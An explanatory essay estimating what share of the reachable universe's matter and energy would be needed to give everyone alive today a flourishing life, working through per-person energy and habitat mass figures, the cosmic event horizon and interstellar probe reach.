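# What Share of the Cosmic Endowment a Flourishing Life for Every Living Person Would Take

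## What the estimate compares

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Philosophers and forecasters use the phrase when they discuss a future in which people or their machines might settle around other stars and keep spreading for billions of years. Most of that discussion concerns beings who do not exist yet. The narrower question here is how much of the endowment a civilization would need to give everyone alive today a flourishing life, meaning a life in which lack of resources does not limit health, security, freedom, company or worthwhile pursuits.

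The answer is a fraction. On top goes the reservation, the resources that the civilization sets aside for the promise so that nobody else may use them. Underneath goes the cosmic endowment:

share = (existing humans × resources per person) ÷ cosmic endowment

"Existing humans" means the 8.3 billion people alive today. Their descendants, and any copies of them, count only where the text says so. This restriction limits the numerator of the fraction, because it fixes the number of people to provide for. Software minds, by contrast, could multiply as fast as someone builds hardware for them, so Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect their claims on a shared fund to be practically insatiable. They compare this to a world where people could feed garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, and societies would have to ration births or let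 their welfare systems go bankrupt.

The resources reserved for people can also exceed what they consume. If the promise includes a Moon that nobody mines, the whole Moon counts in the numerator, even though people consume none of it. The share also has to be calculated separately for energy and matter, since a civilization might have plenty of one and be short of the other.

### Powers of ten

The figure underneath is too long to write out, so the arithmetic uses powers of ten. For example, 10^13 is a 1 followed by thirteen zeros, or ten trillion. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing means subtracting them. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude. Negative exponents stand for small fractions. 10^-2 is one percent, 10^-4 is a hundredth of one percent, and 10^-11 is one part in a hundred billion, or about one second in 3,200 years.

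*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), which started this literature, estimates how many people the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support at once. It assumes that the supercluster has about 10^13 stars, that the resources around each star could power computers doing 10^42 operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10^17 operations per second. That gives 10^25 simulated people per star, or 10^38 in total. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, the paper repeats the calculation with 10^10 biological humans per star, which gives 10^23 in total.

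Those two totals are fifteen orders of magnitude apart, but Bostrom reached the same conclusion with either, because even the smaller one is enormous next to the population of Earth. Large errors matter less when the estimated fraction is very small. If the numerator is ten times too low and the denominator ten times too high, the result is a hundred times too small. That would ruin an estimate of one in twenty but matter much less to an estimate of one in a trillion.

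### Flow and stock

Confusing power with energy can throw the answer off by many orders of magnitude. Energy is an amount, measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy is used or released, and one watt is one joule per second. A kettle that draws 2,000 watts for three minutes uses 360,000 joules. The Sun's power output is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and if that held steady for another five billion years, the Sun would release about 6 × 10^43 joules of energy.

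A share of the cosmic endowment has to compare watts with watts or joules with joules. The two comparisons agree only if the reserved supply and the total supply last equally long. Suppose a civilization reserves a thousandth of a star's output for one billion years, and the star shines for ten billion. The reservation takes 10^-3 of the star's power while it lasts, but 10^-4 of the energy the star emits over its whole life. Duration can change the answer much more than this. Supporting a person for a century and for ten billion years may take exactly the same power, but the total energy differs by a factor of 10^8. An estimate therefore has to specify how long a flourishing life lasts as well as its standard of living.

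Matter, unlike energy, can be reused. The steel in a house is still there after a century, and the owner's neighbours can recycle it afterwards, so the promise ties up matter only for a while. Energy, once used, leaves as waste heat. Sunlight that nobody collects is also lost, and this is the waste in Bostrom's title. His paper opens with suns heating empty rooms, and on his cautious estimate, the lives this unused energy might have supported are being lost at a rate of more than 10^13 per second. He got this rate by dividing 10^23 lives by the roughly 3 × 10^9 seconds in a century.

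### Why anyone wants the number

Any guarantee to living people takes resources from some other use, and in a rich enough future that use may be supporting somebody else's life. Shulman and Bostrom wrote their paper about this conflict. They argue that a digital mind could probably live well on much less than a human body needs, because computing hardware should become cheaper to run than a brain and the mind would not need housing or medicine. They consider a universal basic income paid out of taxes. If digital minds have as good a claim to it as humans do and keep multiplying, an equal payment to everyone eventually falls below what keeps a human alive. A government that tried to equalize benefits instead would send the money to digital minds, because they need the least to live on.

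A civilization that sets aside resources for 8.3 billion humans therefore gives up other uses of them, and on some moral views the loss per unit of resources is large. Whether that is a serious objection to the promise depends largely on how much it would set aside.

The idea that the number might be small took about two decades to become clear. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom mainly argued that humanity should care more about whether it ever settles the wider universe than about how soon. Near the end, he asked what astronomical resources would be worth to people already alive, and found the answer unclear. Bill Gates does not seem to have dramatically greater well-being than many people of far more modest means, which suggests that wealth soon stops helping. But future technology might convert resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom saw no clear reason why the value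 of further gains in these must diminish. That uncertainty still affects the numerator of the fraction. If the benefits level off, there is a natural limit to the resources a flourishing life takes; if they do not, whoever writes the promise has to choose one.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, built an argument on the assumption that the benefits do level off. In a 2018 talk in London at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, he supposed for illustration that well-being rises with the logarithm of resources, so that every doubling adds the same amount. If two parties start with half a unit each, the total grows by 50 percent, and one party takes 90 percent of it, the other drops from 0.5 to 0.15. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, the other still ends up with 100 units, two hundred times what it had. The party that takes 90 percent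 also gains little by doing so, because an even split would already have given it about ten doublings, and the larger share adds less than one more. Since trying to take everything also risks a fight, Drexler concluded that each side does best by aiming for a division the others would regard as reasonably fair.

That argument depends heavily on the logarithm. Someone who thinks every additional star is worth as much as the last one, as a strict utilitarian might, loses in proportion to whatever they concede. Shulman and Bostrom proposed a division that they thought both this person and Drexler's easily satisfied person would find almost as good as getting everything. Nearly all resources would go to "super-beneficiaries", their term for beings far better than humans at turning resources into well-being, and humans would get 0.01 percent. That share, 10^-4, was an illustration and was not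 derived from what a good human life requires, so their paper leaves open whether living people would need all of it, a tiny part of it, or more.

In the past year the discussion has turned to ownership. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argued that full automation would probably make inequality grow without any obvious limit. Patel, summarizing the essay, described the descendants of today's most patient AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". Scott Alexander responded to the resulting anxiety in January 2026 with *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that even if a few oligarchs did capture the future, a reader's worst case would be a moon made habitable like Earth, in a galaxy belonging to a philanthropic billionaire. Simon Lermen, in *On Owning Galaxies*, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, both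 doubted that human property claims would last long enough for any of this to matter.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it offers as a recommendation for handling advanced AI. The epilogue and a supplement on space governance discuss who gets how many galaxies. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group kept this material out of the main text because it feared policymakers in Washington would find it too strange. In August Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discussed how to enforce such claims across galaxies.

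The dispute over that epilogue shows why the amount of resources a promise would commit matters in deciding when to make it. The supplement argues for dividing resources early because people who expect bargaining power to decide the division will spend the critical years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds the worry that a country with a temporary lead could seize unowned resources in the Solar System and make the lead permanent.

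The argument against this is that early divisions are hard to undo. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to letting the distribution of wealth in one decade permanently determine who owns what. It proposes allocating everything within the first 1,000 light-years now and leaving each later shell of space to some future competition or civic process. The supplement has a milder version, which would hand out 10 percent of resources now, another 10 percent in a century and another 10 percent in a millennium.

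A guarantee to living people fits into either scheme if it takes only a small share of the endowment. A civilization could then make the promise at once and leave nearly everything else undecided. If keeping the promise took half the endowment, making it would settle much of the future, and the objections to early division would fully apply.

### The steps

The estimate takes six steps, in this order.

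1. Cost the lives. Put a figure in watts and tonnes on a flourishing life, at several levels of generosity, and multiply by 8.3 billion.
2. Size the endowment. Work out how far a civilization starting from Earth could get before the expansion of space carries the remaining galaxies out of reach, and how much usable matter and energy lies within that distance.
3. Divide the first figure by the second, for promises from modest to extravagant, keeping flows over flows and stocks over stocks.
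4. Add the cost of delay. Early expansion has to start from the resources near Earth, the same ones that living people would be using, and a civilization that sets out later reaches less.
5. Test for local scarcity. If expansion stalls or never begins, the Solar System may be all there is to share, and the bottom of the fraction shrinks accordingly.
6. Convert resources into value. The resource share is the fraction of matter and energy reserved. The value share is the fraction of achievable value lost by reserving it, and it depends on whether twice the resources can do twice as much good.

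## Costing a flourishing life in energy and matter

A human body runs on about 100 watts. Someone who eats 2,000 to 2,150 kilocalories a day takes in 8.4 to 9 million joules, which averages 97 to 104 watts over the day's 86,400 seconds. The smallest conceivable promise to living people would cover only this energy. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, put it at 800 gigawatts, or 8 × 10^11 watts, for all of humanity. At 100 watts each, 8.3 billion people would use 830 gigawatts.

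The 100 watts a human body uses don't cover shelter, light or medicine, so a flourishing life takes more power. The estimates below range from the body's needs alone to a lavish standard of living, each multiplied by 8.3 billion people.

Statisticians usually publish energy use as an annual total per person in gigajoules (GJ), each a billion joules. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so one gigajoule a year is a steady flow of about 32 watts. Fifteen gigajoules a year is a little under 500 watts, and 75 is about 2.4 kilowatts.

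| Standard of living | GJ per person per year | Power per person | Power for 8.3 billion people | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Body alone | 3.2 | 100 W | 8.3 × 10^11 W | Measurement |
| Decent living in 2050 | 15.3 | 485 W | 4.0 × 10^12 W | Engineering model |
| World average, 2018 | 79 | 2.5 kW | 2.1 × 10^13 W | Energy statistics |
| United States, 2018 | 284 | 9 kW | 7.5 × 10^13 W | Energy statistics |
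| Space habitat with sunlit farms | about 1,100 | up to 34 kW | 2.8 × 10^14 W | Paper design from 1975 |
| Very rich | 3,200 | 100 kW | 8.3 × 10^14 W | Stipulation |
| Lavish standard | 32,000 | 1 MW | 8.3 × 10^15 W | Stipulation |

From bottom to top the cost rises by four orders of magnitude. Most of the research concerns the lower half.

### The energy for decent living

Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues (2020), in *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, estimated the least energy that could give everyone on Earth decent material conditions in 2050. They started from Rao and Min's inventory of material needs, which includes food, housing, water, clothes, hospitals, schools, phones and transport. For each item, they chose an amount that seemed enough and multiplied it by the energy that the most efficient available technology needs per unit. For example, four kilograms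 of new clothes a year at 100 megajoules per kilogram takes 0.4 GJ. Twenty litres of hot water a day, at 96 to 220 kilojoules per litre depending on the climate, takes 0.7 to 1.6 GJ a year.

These items added up to 15.3 GJ per person per year. Food and transport took about 3 GJ each, and housing, health care and hygiene about 1.5 GJ each. Clothing, education and communications together took nearly 2 GJ. The remaining 3 GJ went to freight, shops and building power supplies. Across 119 countries, the requirement varied only from 13 to 18.4 GJ. It was near the bottom of that range in Rwanda and highest in Kyrgyzstan, where people need more heating and travel longer distances. Actual consumption in the same countries ranged from under 5 GJ to over 200.

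This number is optimistic, and the method tends to underestimate because, as Millward-Hopkins and colleagues point out, anyone adding up a list is more likely to forget an item than to count one twice. They also assumed that advanced low-energy buildings would replace all the world's housing. The total rose to about 24 GJ a year when they loosened the assumptions about consumption, and to 26 with less advanced technology. Loosening both gave about 40 GJ, or 1.3 kilowatts. An error of that size would ruin a national energy plan, but it is less than half an order of magnitude on a ladder that spans four.

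A bigger doubt is whether decent living is the right target. The model allows each person 15 square metres of floor space, with four people to a household and one laptop between them. Private cars and flights are scarce. Someone who wanted to live alone, or to visit friends on another continent every month, would soon exceed these limits, and a flourishing life ought to leave room for such things. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues describe the items in their inventory as prerequisites for well-being that do not guarantee it. So 485 watts works better as a minimum than as an estimate of what a flourishing life takes.

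Their figure also counts final energy, the energy that reaches the user, such as electricity at the socket or petrol in the tank. The figures for the world and the United States count primary energy, which also includes losses in power stations and refineries. Current primary use is nearly 600 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion gigajoules). Millward-Hopkins and colleagues put their global total of 149 exajoules more than 60 percent below current final use, so current final use is above 370 exajoules. Switching measures therefore changes a rung by less than a factor of two.

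### Where national well-being levels off

Researchers can also estimate the threshold from national data. In *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), Jackson, Ahlström and colleagues compared primary energy use per person with nine national measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness, food supply and air quality. They took the best performance any country achieved at each level of energy use, then looked for the point where that maximum stopped improving. The data covered 140 countries from 1971 to 2018, and the team tried to separate energy that raises well-being from energy that countries waste or use for other purposes, such as trade (Stanford News, *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health*, 2022).

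Eight of the nine measures improved steeply and then levelled off between 10 and 75 GJ per person a year, five of them below 30. Air quality, the ninth, kept improving up to 125 GJ, about what Denmark used per person in 2018. Jackson and colleagues calculated that the world average of 79 GJ, if shared equally, could in principle bring every country to at least 95 percent of the best performance on every measure.

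Earlier work put the threshold higher. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues cite cross-country research in which social outcomes stop improving only above 100 to 150 GJ per person per year. Part of the gap may come from how energy use is counted, since a rich country that imports steel and electronics appears to use less energy than it does unless the total includes the energy used to make them abroad. Across the two ranges, national well-being stops improving with energy use somewhere between about 2.4 and 4.8 kilowatts per person. Americans use about twice the upper figure.

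This evidence is limited because several of the measures have a limit by definition. No country can supply more than 100 percent of its people with electricity or sanitation, and infant mortality cannot fall below zero. The curves for these measures must flatten eventually, even if more energy would be useful for other purposes.

The comparison also doesn't establish causes. Countries with good hospitals and high incomes tend to use a lot of energy, but the energy use may result from the wealth that also paid for the hospitals. Jackson and colleagues qualify their claim about 79 GJ with "assuming no other limiting factors", which is a large assumption, since a village can have plenty of electricity and still lack a doctor. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues report that countries have tended over time to reach good social outcomes with less energy, so factors other than energy must also contribute.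 A study summarized on the P2P Foundation wiki page *Satisfying Human Needs at Low Energy Use* links good public services to both better-met needs and lower energy requirements. Guaranteeing someone 75 GJ a year would not by itself guarantee the results that the best-performing countries achieve with it.

Cross-country studies could instead set the threshold too high. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues argue that because these studies take present societies as given, they include present waste, such as consumption that people take on for status or because their town has no buses.

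The most serious limit on an estimate about a spacefaring civilization is the range of the data. No country has ever used 100 kilowatts per person, let alone a megawatt, so we cannot tell from existing countries' records what people would do with that much. Medicine that stopped ageing might take a great deal of energy, or very little. The evidence does support the narrower claim that, with present technology, energy stops being the main limit on health and basic provision at a few kilowatts per person. Any case for going higher therefore has to rest on things that people cannot yet buy or that these nine measures do not count.

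### Sunlight on the crops

Energy statistics leave out the sunlight that falls on fields because it is free on Earth, but a civilization that collects starlight has to count it.

In 1975 a ten-week summer study by NASA and Stanford University designed a space settlement for 10,000 people in a wheel 1,800 metres across that would turn once a minute to imitate gravity. Its main numbers are in *A Tour of the Colony*, a chapter on the National Space Society's site. Solar cells would supply the habitat with 50 megawatts of electricity, or 5 kilowatts per person. Other space-settlement plans have similar figures. Space Studies Institute's *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony* has 5.6 kilowatts per person, including 2 kilowatts to run the colony itself, and another proposal on the National Space Society's site allows 10 kilowatts per person.

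Most of the energy in the Stanford design is sunlight, not electricity. Each person has 20 square metres of farm, which receives up to 1,000 watts of sunlight per square metre, or 20 kilowatts in all. Another 43 square metres of housing and community space receives 200 watts per square metre, or 8.6 kilowatts, when the mirrors let daylight in. Including electricity, the total is at most about 34 kilowatts per person, nearly four times the energy use of an American on Earth.

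The 20 kilowatts of farm light per person yield roughly 100 watts of food, a 200-fold loss. The bottom rung, Yudkowsky's 800 gigawatts, covers only the energy that people's bodies use. Growing their food in the 1975 way would take up to 1.7 × 10^14 watts of light. A future civilization might avoid most of that loss by making food directly from electricity and raw materials. The Stanford group considered direct synthesis but set it aside because it was not yet economically feasible.

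### The top two rungs

The 100-kilowatt level is a round number, and no study shows that people need that much. It covers the space habitat, including its sunlit farms, and leaves about twice that amount for other uses.

The lavish standard has a clearer origin, but it also does not come from people's needs. It is the share of power each person would get if humanity used Earth's sustainable capacity in full and divided it equally. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman started from the sunlight that reaches the top of Earth's atmosphere, about 2 × 10^17 watts. He takes 5 or 10 percent of that to be near what Earth could sustain before waste heat became a problem, and says capturing that much would provide a million watts each. For 8.3 billion people, it works out to between 1.2 and 2.4 megawatts each, so he rounded down.

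Shulman calculated that if computers and robots became as energy-efficient as biology, one person's megawatt could run 50,000 minds at the human brain's 20 watts, or 10,000 robots at the human body's 100 watts. At $100 an hour, each mind working around the clock would do $876,000 worth of work a year, and all 50,000 would do about $44 billion worth. (Shulman rounds the salary up to a million dollars and gets more than $50 billion.) Together they would do as much work for one person as roughly 200,000 professionals on forty-hour weeks. This can reasonably be called lavish, though there is no way to test whether it makes for a flourishing life.

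The evidence is weaker for the higher levels. The body's 100 watts and the two national averages are measurements, and people live at those levels now. The 485 watts for decent living combines engineering measurements with a judgement about how much is enough. Nobody has built the space habitat. The top two levels are choices, and a reader who finds them too low can multiply them by ten or a thousand and scale the final share by the same factor.

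But every rung measures energy used, and power systems always lose some of what they collect. If solar panels turned a third of the light into electricity, providing a megawatt of electricity would require reserving three megawatts of starlight.

### The tonnage of a home

For matter, the Stanford design is the most useful starting point, because its engineers had to list everything that 10,000 people would need in a place with no soil, air or ground. Its mass is usually given as ten million tonnes, or 1,000 tonnes per person, which roughly matches the itemized total of 10.7 million tonnes, or about 1,070 per person. The shield weighs 9.9 million tonnes, 93 percent of the total. The structure, including the shell, windows and spokes, adds 212,000 tonnes, the contents 530,000 and the air 44,000.

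| What the reservation covers | Tonnes per person | Tonnes for 8.3 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soil, water, buildings, machines and belongings | 53 | 4.4 × 10^11 |
| The same, plus shell, windows and air | 79 | 6.5 × 10^11 |
| The same, plus the radiation shield | 1,070 | 8.9 × 10^12 |
| Lavish standard | 1,000 | 8.3 × 10^12 |
| A private hectare in the same kind of habitat | 160,000 | 1.3 × 10^15 |

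If each person needed 1,000 tonnes, everyone alive would together need 8.3 × 10^12 tonnes. A ball of rock with that mass and a density of three tonnes per cubic metre would be about 17 kilometres across.

The shield is a layer of fused lunar soil 1.7 metres thick that stops cosmic rays, fast particles that would damage the colonists' cells. On Earth, about ten tonnes of air above every square metre does this job. The Stanford group calculated that 4.5 tonnes per square metre would keep the yearly dose below their limit. But the shield has to surround the tube, which has about three times as much surface as floor, so each square metre of floor needs nearly 15 tonnes of shielding.

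Larger habitats have less surface to shield per inhabitant. The National Space Society's copy of the study's chapter on alternatives describes a sphere for 75,000 people with a mass of about 700 tonnes per person before contents, and a cylinder for 820,000 people whose listed masses total only about 100 tonnes per person. The cylinder's figure appears to be an error. The chapter lists 60.3 million square metres of surface and 23.3 million tonnes of shielding, but at 4.5 tonnes per square metre that surface needs about 270 million tonnes. This correction raises the cylinder's mass to about 400 tonnes per person. Larger habitats therefore reduce the mass per person by a factor of only two or three, and 1,000 tonnes remains a fair working figure for a shielded home in space.

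A thousand tonnes of matter per person is a much less generous allowance than a megawatt of power. It is enough for a place in a town where each person has 67 square metres for everything, including farmland and machinery. The flat the study describes for a visitor has 49 square metres. Someone living at the lavish standard would have 50,000 artificial assistants but roughly the living space of a city dweller.

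A total in tonnes also doesn't show that the habitat needs some elements that are scarce where it would be built. Nearly all of its mass is lunar rubble, which almost any rock could replace. The designers expected to bring the carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen from Earth, at least at first. The air alone contains about 2.2 tonnes of nitrogen per person.

Building a home takes energy as well as matter. Launching 1,000 tonnes off the Moon takes at least 3 × 10^12 joules, about a month of a one-megawatt allowance. Even if real machinery needed ten times the minimum, the home would take less than a year of its owner's allowance.

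### What could raise the bill

Very long lives take more total energy but not more power. One megawatt for each of 8.3 billion people adds up to 2.6 × 10^25 joules over a century and 2.6 × 10^32 over a billion years. The matter needed depends on how well a household recycles. With perfect recycling, it can use the same 1,000 tonnes forever, but if it loses a millionth of its stock each year, it must replace the equivalent of the whole stock every million years. Over ten billion years it would need ten million tonnes, unless someone recovered the losses.

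Private land can greatly increase the mass needed. In the Stanford design, every square metre of floor takes about 16 tonnes of habitat, so a private hectare takes 160,000 tonnes. A hectare each for everyone alive would use a ball of rock about 95 kilometres across. The big cylinder, with the shielding corrected, needs only about 7 tonnes per square metre, including soil and contents.

People who stay on Earth need none of this, since the planet already supplies air, ground and shielding. But if the promise includes leaving Earth as it is, the whole planet must be reserved, including its core. That is about 7 × 10^11 tonnes for each person now alive, or 700 million times the lavish standard. An undisturbed planet would take far more matter than anything else a promise might include, and a great many people would want one.

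The energy a person's pursuits could use has no natural limit. Someone who wanted to take a 1,000-tonne home to another star at one percent of the speed of light would need 4.5 × 10^18 joules to get it up to speed. That is 143,000 years of a one-megawatt allowance, not counting engine losses or the energy needed to slow down. A research institute with a million artificial minds, at 20 watts each, would use 20 megawatts. No finite allowance covers every project that somebody might find worthwhile, so any promise has to exclude some ambitions. The definition of a flourishing life should therefore be read as requiring that resources not limit ordinary worthwhile pursuits, which might include having an excellent laboratory but probably not owning a starship.

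### What could lower it

Networks and data centres need much less energy than travel or buildings. In the model of decent living, they use about 0.4 GJ per person per year, or 13 watts, assuming heavy use, while transport uses about 3 GJ, or 95 watts. If people were happy to meet in virtual places and own virtual estates, much of the demand for land and journeys would disappear. The saving would depend on what those places contained, though. A virtual town with a thousand inhabitants who each thought as well as a human would need 20 kilowatts at brain-like efficiency, more than twice what an American uses now, and those inhabitants might have claims of their own.

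Living as software would take even less energy. A digital mind that matched the brain's 20 watts would use a fifth of the power a body does, and 8.3 billion of them would need 1.7 × 10^11 watts. Nobody has built such a mind, and the figure assumes that computers can equal the brain's efficiency. Physics allows that efficiency, since brains already achieve it. Bostrom's 2003 estimate of 10^25 simulated people around each star implies a similar figure, since dividing the Sun's output by that number gives 38 watts each.

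Most of the saving comes from no longer needing the body's surroundings. Replacing a body with a computer as efficient as its brain cuts power use by a factor of five, but counting the sunlit farm and shielded home the body needs raises that factor to about 1,700. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, the energy that supports one human for a month would support ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. If each digital mind runs on 20 watts, the human uses 2.4 kilowatts, almost exactly today's world average per person.

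A digital person could also use the saved energy to run faster. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones, perhaps millions, and that over a wide range doubling the speed would take about twice the hardware. At a thousand times human speed, 20 watts becomes 20 kilowatts. At a million times, it becomes 20 megawatts, well above the lavish standard, and the person would live a million years of experience per calendar year. Whether that counts as one generous life or a great many lives depends on how the promise measures time.

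The low figure also applies only to people who agree to become software, and some would refuse, because they doubt that the digital version would be them or because they like having a body. A civilization that wanted to be sure it could provide for everyone would have to budget for these people too. If one person in a thousand refused and kept the lavish standard, those 8.3 million people would use 8.3 × 10^12 watts, about fifty times as much as all the digital people together.

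## Estimating what an expanding civilization could reach

The power requirements so far range from about 10^12 watts, enough to run 8.3 billion human bodies and nothing else, to nearly 10^16 watts at the lavish standard. Expressing them as a share of the cosmic endowment requires an estimate of its size. Published estimates range from 10^13 to 10^23 stars, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how far probes can travel. The choice of energy source matters at least as much, since starlight is a very small part of the energy that stars contain.

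### Why the reach is finite

Space is expanding, but gravity will hold the Milky Way together with the 54 other galaxies of its Local Group. Everything outside that group is receding, and the expansion is speeding up. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated how far anything leaving Earth could get if the standard model of cosmology is right. In that model, a constant background energy called dark energy drives the acceleration, and in the long run distances between groups of galaxies double every 12 billion years.

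The accelerating expansion of space limits how far even light leaving today can travel. On a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance, the light crosses one light year in its first year. Once distances between galaxies have doubled, it crosses only half a light year of the map per year, and after another doubling, a quarter. If distances doubled every 12 billion years, the light would cover 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion and 2.2 billion in the 12 billion after that. Because each step is half the one before, the total would never pass 17.3 billion. Space is currently growing at a slightly faster proportional rate than it will in the long run, so Ord's full calculation gives a lower limit of 16.5 billion light years.

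A sphere of that radius around Earth is the reachable universe for something moving at the speed of light. Cosmologists call its edge the event horizon and often give its distance as a redshift, the amount by which expansion has stretched the light from objects there. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article, puts the edge at a redshift of about 1.8, which agrees with Ord. The observable universe extends to 46.4 billion light years, so less than 5 percent of its galaxies are within reach.

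The sphere's radius on the map also shrinks by about one light year every year, which removes about three galaxies on average. They leave in clumps, since a group or cluster crosses the edge together. Ord estimates that 20 billion galaxies are still inside, so a year of delay puts only about one part in five billion out of reach.

These estimates depend on dark energy staying constant, or nearly so. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10 percent of that value. If w were between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would keep accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies would still be finite. Above −1/3, there would be no limit on how many galaxies a civilization could eventually reach, and below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets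 and atoms. A modest error in w would therefore change the size of the reachable region but leave it finite.

### How far probes get

Probes travel slower than light, so they can't reach everything within 16.5 billion light years. A probe that kept up a constant fraction of light speed would cover the same fraction of that distance. The volume it could reach is proportional to the cube of that fraction, so a probe with a top speed of 10 percent of light speed could reach a thousandth of the matter within that distance.

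Maintaining a constant speed is difficult, though, because the universe's expansion gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* finds that human crews would have to keep accelerating just to maintain their speed. Ord suggests that probes could instead make many shorter trips and return to full speed at each stop.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) assumed that probes would coast the whole way. They solved the equations of motion for an expanding universe numerically and multiplied the reachable volume by the average density of galaxies. The table compares their results with Ord's rule for probes that keep their speed.

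| Launch speed | Distance if probes coast | Galaxies if probes coast | Distance if probes keep their speed | Galaxies if probes keep their speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 8.3 billion light years | 2.5 billion |
| 80% | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 13.2 billion | 10 billion |
| 99% | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 16.3 billion | 19 billion |

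At half the speed of light, the two methods disagree by a factor of about twenty. A coasting probe gets half as far, so it can reach only about an eighth of the volume. The remaining factor of two arises because Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies. Recalculating their galaxy counts from their stated inputs gives results about 10 percent lower than they published, too small a difference to matter here.

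Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) estimates that probes could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars at 50 percent of light speed and 2 × 10^20 at 99 percent. A LessWrong post, *How big is the cosmic endowment*, reprints the passage, and a wiki entry that Pablo (2022) edited on the Effective Altruism Forum rounds the range to 10^18 to 10^20. Both of Bostrom's numbers equal Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts multiplied by about 50 billion stars per galaxy, so they are probably the same estimate in different units and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives 4 × 10^20 stars but no speed.

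Bostrom's 2003 estimate of 10^13 stars is much smaller because it covers only the Virgo Supercluster. He wrote that the supercluster contains only a small part of the colonizable resources but was big enough to make his point. Ord's range of 10^21 to 10^23 stars, for the whole sphere reachable at light speed, is the highest, but its upper end is inconsistent with his own figures for mass, discussed below.

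### What the fast probes assume

The speeds in the table depend on how a probe stops. Armstrong and Sandberg imagined a self-copying machine of 30 grams that lands on an asteroid in the target galaxy and builds whatever comes next. A fixed launcher near the Sun would accelerate the probe carrying it, so the probe would need a rocket only to slow down. A 35-tonne probe could stop from half the speed of light using nuclear fission, and a 15-tonne probe could stop from 80 percent using fusion. Stopping from 99 percent with fusion would take a probe of more than a billion tonnes, so they switched to antimatter, which reduces the probe's mass to 5 kilograms.

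In "Eternity in Six Hours", the energy for the launches comes from a Dyson swarm built out of Mercury. Each batch of collectors would power the mining of the next, and on the paper's assumptions the planet would be gone in 31 years. The fusion fleet, which would need the most energy, would then use six hours of the Sun's output, hence the title. With 500-tonne replicators, the mass of a 1980 design that used conservative technology, the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output. Even that is short next to the billions of years the probes would spend travelling, so launch energy doesn't limit the reach.

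Dust might limit how far probes can travel. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive rises exponentially with the distance, the density of dangerous dust and the width of the probe. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that the farthest galaxies would need about 31 probes each and rounded up to 40. They called dust and rocket efficiency the two weakest points of the design, and wrote that ten times more large grains would make it problematic to get beyond the Local Group. Their formula supports this for the fastest probes, which would then need nearly 10^15 launches per distant galaxy.

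The slower probes look safer in the paper, since two per galaxy are enough. But that result assumes that every probe has a cross-section of only one square centimetre while it coasts. A 15-tonne probe as dense as iron would then be a needle 19 kilometres long. A probe of more ordinary proportions would meet thousands of times as much dust and would need shielding, such as a light screen flying ahead, which Armstrong and Sandberg mention but leave out of their numbers. Known energy sources allow half the speed of light, but it is not a safe floor for probe speed unless the shielding problem is solved.

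### Starlight and the energy in mass

A civilization that surrounds stars with collectors can capture their light. Ord puts the output of the Milky Way at 4 × 10^37 watts and the output of everything inside the light-speed sphere at 4 × 10^46 watts. The sphere holds 20 billion galaxies but emits only a billion times as much light as the Milky Way, because most galaxies are much smaller. These totals are safer to use than a star count multiplied by the Sun's output, which for 10^21 stars gives a figure about ten times too high because the typical star is much dimmer than the Sun.

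Even 4 × 10^46 watts is generous, because it assumes that every star will shine as it does today when the collectors arrive. At a constant speed, probes would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 90 percent within 60 billion. Sun-like stars last about ten billion years, so many of today's would die before the probes arrived. The light would come from newer stars and from small red dwarfs, which burn for trillions of years.

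Stars also release only a tiny part of their mass-energy as light. By Einstein's equation, a kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10^16 joules, so the Sun's 2 × 10^30 kilograms amount to 1.8 × 10^47 joules. This is about 3,000 times the energy of the sunlight it will release over the next five billion years. Ord calculates that stars in general will convert less than 0.1 percent of their mass into starlight.

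A civilization could get more energy from matter by letting it spiral into black holes. The matter heats up as it falls and gives off 5.7 percent of its mass as light, at least 57 times as much as it would have given off in a star. Astronomers see this happen in nature, but nobody knows how to build a power station around it, and Ord notes that it has engineering obstacles. If it works, arriving late matters much less, because the starlight that escaped in the meantime was less than a thousandth of the mass. A civilization could also use the matter quickly or slowly, so a share based on it has to compare total energy needed with total energy available.

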